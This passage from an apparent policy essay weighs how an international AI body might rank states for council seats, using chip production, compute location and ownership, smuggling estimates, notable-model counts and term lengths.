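Taiwan's TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip, so no supplier is more important than Taiwan. But Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations, and China claims it as its territory. If membership were open only to UN members, the IAEA rule would exclude Taiwan whatever its score, and no other state could take its place by making the same chips.

The website World Trade Atlas explains that a widely used trade database has no row for Taiwan and includes its exports in "Other Asia, nes", meaning countries not specified elsewhere. That group had the largest share of world exports of integrated circuits in 2024, at 23.9 per cent, so a board that ranked states on those figures would have a statistical category in first place instead of a state.

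Crediting Taiwan's production to China would be the worst solution. Beijing would get a stronger claim to a seat from factories it does not control, and it could tell the board nothing about how they worked. The IAEA offers a better precedent. It stopped recognising the government in Taipei in 1971 but still applies safeguards to Taiwan's reactors. The World Trade Organization goes further and admits Taiwan as a separate customs territory. Like the IAEA, an AI body could inspect facilities in Taiwan, in this case chip factories, without giving it a seat. It could also invite Taiwanese experts to technical committees. The people who know most about AI chips would still have no vote. This is a serious drawback, but China would be unlikely to join on other terms.

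### Capacity that belongs to someone else

A ranking by location gives a country credit for chips that foreign companies own and use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that people can use many of these systems remotely, so a cluster's location does not show who benefits from it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates a company's home country from the country where production takes place, and warns that neither connection proves that a government has control. Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through production on its territory.

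China's share of the world's compute shows how much depends on the basis. The last row is an illustrative calculation.

| What counts as China's | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|
| AI clusters in China, May 2025 | 15% |
| Compute that has ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% |
| Compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Compute that Chinese companies use, including rented capacity abroad | 13 to 17% |

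The first figure comes from Epoch AI, and the ownership estimate comes from its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The range in the last row depends on how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. iG cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which expected about 24 per cent of China's compute to come from foreign data centres by the end of 2026. Dividing the 10 per cent in China by 0.76 gives about 13 per cent. *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, puts the rented share at two-fifths, which gives about 17 per cent. These estimates don't all cover the same chips or dates, so the range is only a rough guide.

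China would probably have a seat on any of these bases. The choice matters more to countries such as Malaysia, where both American and Chinese companies have built data centres. Alibaba's cloud business alone has six there. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said on ChinaTalk that Singapore ranked third in AI chip imports relative to the size of its economy, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. If compute were counted by location, Malaysia could challenge Australia to lead South East Asia and the Pacific. If it were counted by ownership, Malaysia's claim would be weak, because the compute would count for the United States or China.

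The same question arose in the dispute over Liberia's ships, and for an AI body the answer depends on what the body does. If it inspects data centres, location is the better basis, because the host government can let inspectors in, supply electricity records and enforce a closure. If it approves models before release, the developer's home country matters more. Counting both location and home country would credit the United States twice for most of its chips, since five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch.

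The developer's home country can also be hard to determine. Stanford credits a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so a joint project can count in full for two countries. Poleg splits the credit equally. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Stanford's tally by company counts its research under Google. Google produced 12 notable models in 2025, while the United Kingdom received credit for one, which suggests that most of DeepMind's work counts as American. With credit for five, the United Kingdom would tie with South Korea for third place.

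### Company secrets and missing chips

A rule based on published data works only if the data is published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how long they train their largest models or how much data they use, and Stanford says that this prevents a full comparison of American and Chinese training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calls the public data fragmented and fills the gaps with company accounts, analysts and media reports. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an inventory of individual sites, covered an estimated 44 per cent of global compute in September 2026. Any dispute over tenth place would be hardest to settle if it depended on the other 56 per cent.

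Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, because smugglers try to hide where the chips go. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, equivalent to about 2 to 9 per cent of the world's 17.1 million. The difference between the two estimates is more than three times the largest share that the tenth-placed country could hold.

The error doesn't threaten China's rank, but it can give another country a false claim to a seat. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Anyone relying on Malaysia's records would count about $3 billion worth of servers as still in Malaysia after they had left, which would strengthen its claim to a seat.

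Nearly all these figures also come from one private organisation, Epoch, which decides which models are notable, estimates each country's compute and lists the clusters. Lloyd's Register was in the same position when France objected to relying on its tonnage figures. Epoch's estimates may well be the best available, but a government that lost a seat because of them would have good reason to ask who had checked them. An AI body could require its members to report their chips and could then verify the reports, as Spain wanted the IAEA to do with reactor capacity. That would help with later councils, but the members would still have to choose the first one from outside estimates.

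### One-year and three-year terms

AI capacity grows so fast that any ranking is out of date within months. Epoch's Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Stanford estimates that the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate continued, the chips in use at the start of a three-year term would make up less than 3 per cent of the stock at the end, compared with about 30 per cent for a one-year term.

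But countries' shares change much more slowly than the total. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, citing Epoch's data, reports that the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The countries ranked first and second did not change.

The lead among individual models changes faster. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* says that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and that Anthropic's leading model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Fudan University says that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. A seat for the country with the best model could therefore have changed hands within a year, while a ranking by number of models would have kept both countries in place.

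| Notable models | United States | China | American models per Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 61 | 15 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Three years together | 151 | 60 | 2.5 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Fudan's summary of the Stanford reports. They may not match the latest database exactly, since Epoch keeps adding older models to it. Because of these additions, a state could discover after an election that it had qualified two years earlier.

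The length of a term hardly matters for the two leaders, but it matters a great deal for Canada, France and the United Kingdom, which each had one notable model in 2025. Under one-year terms, any of the three could lose its claim to a seat because a single company delayed a release. Under three-year terms, its 2025 model would support a seat until 2028, by which time the country might have no developer near the frontier.

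Averaging three years of data would protect these countries from a single bad year, but the average would be slow to reflect real change. Across all three years, the United States had 2.5 notable models for each Chinese one, although by 2025 the ratio had fallen to 1.7. A country rising as fast as China, but from 11th place, could wait years for a seat that its latest figures already justified.
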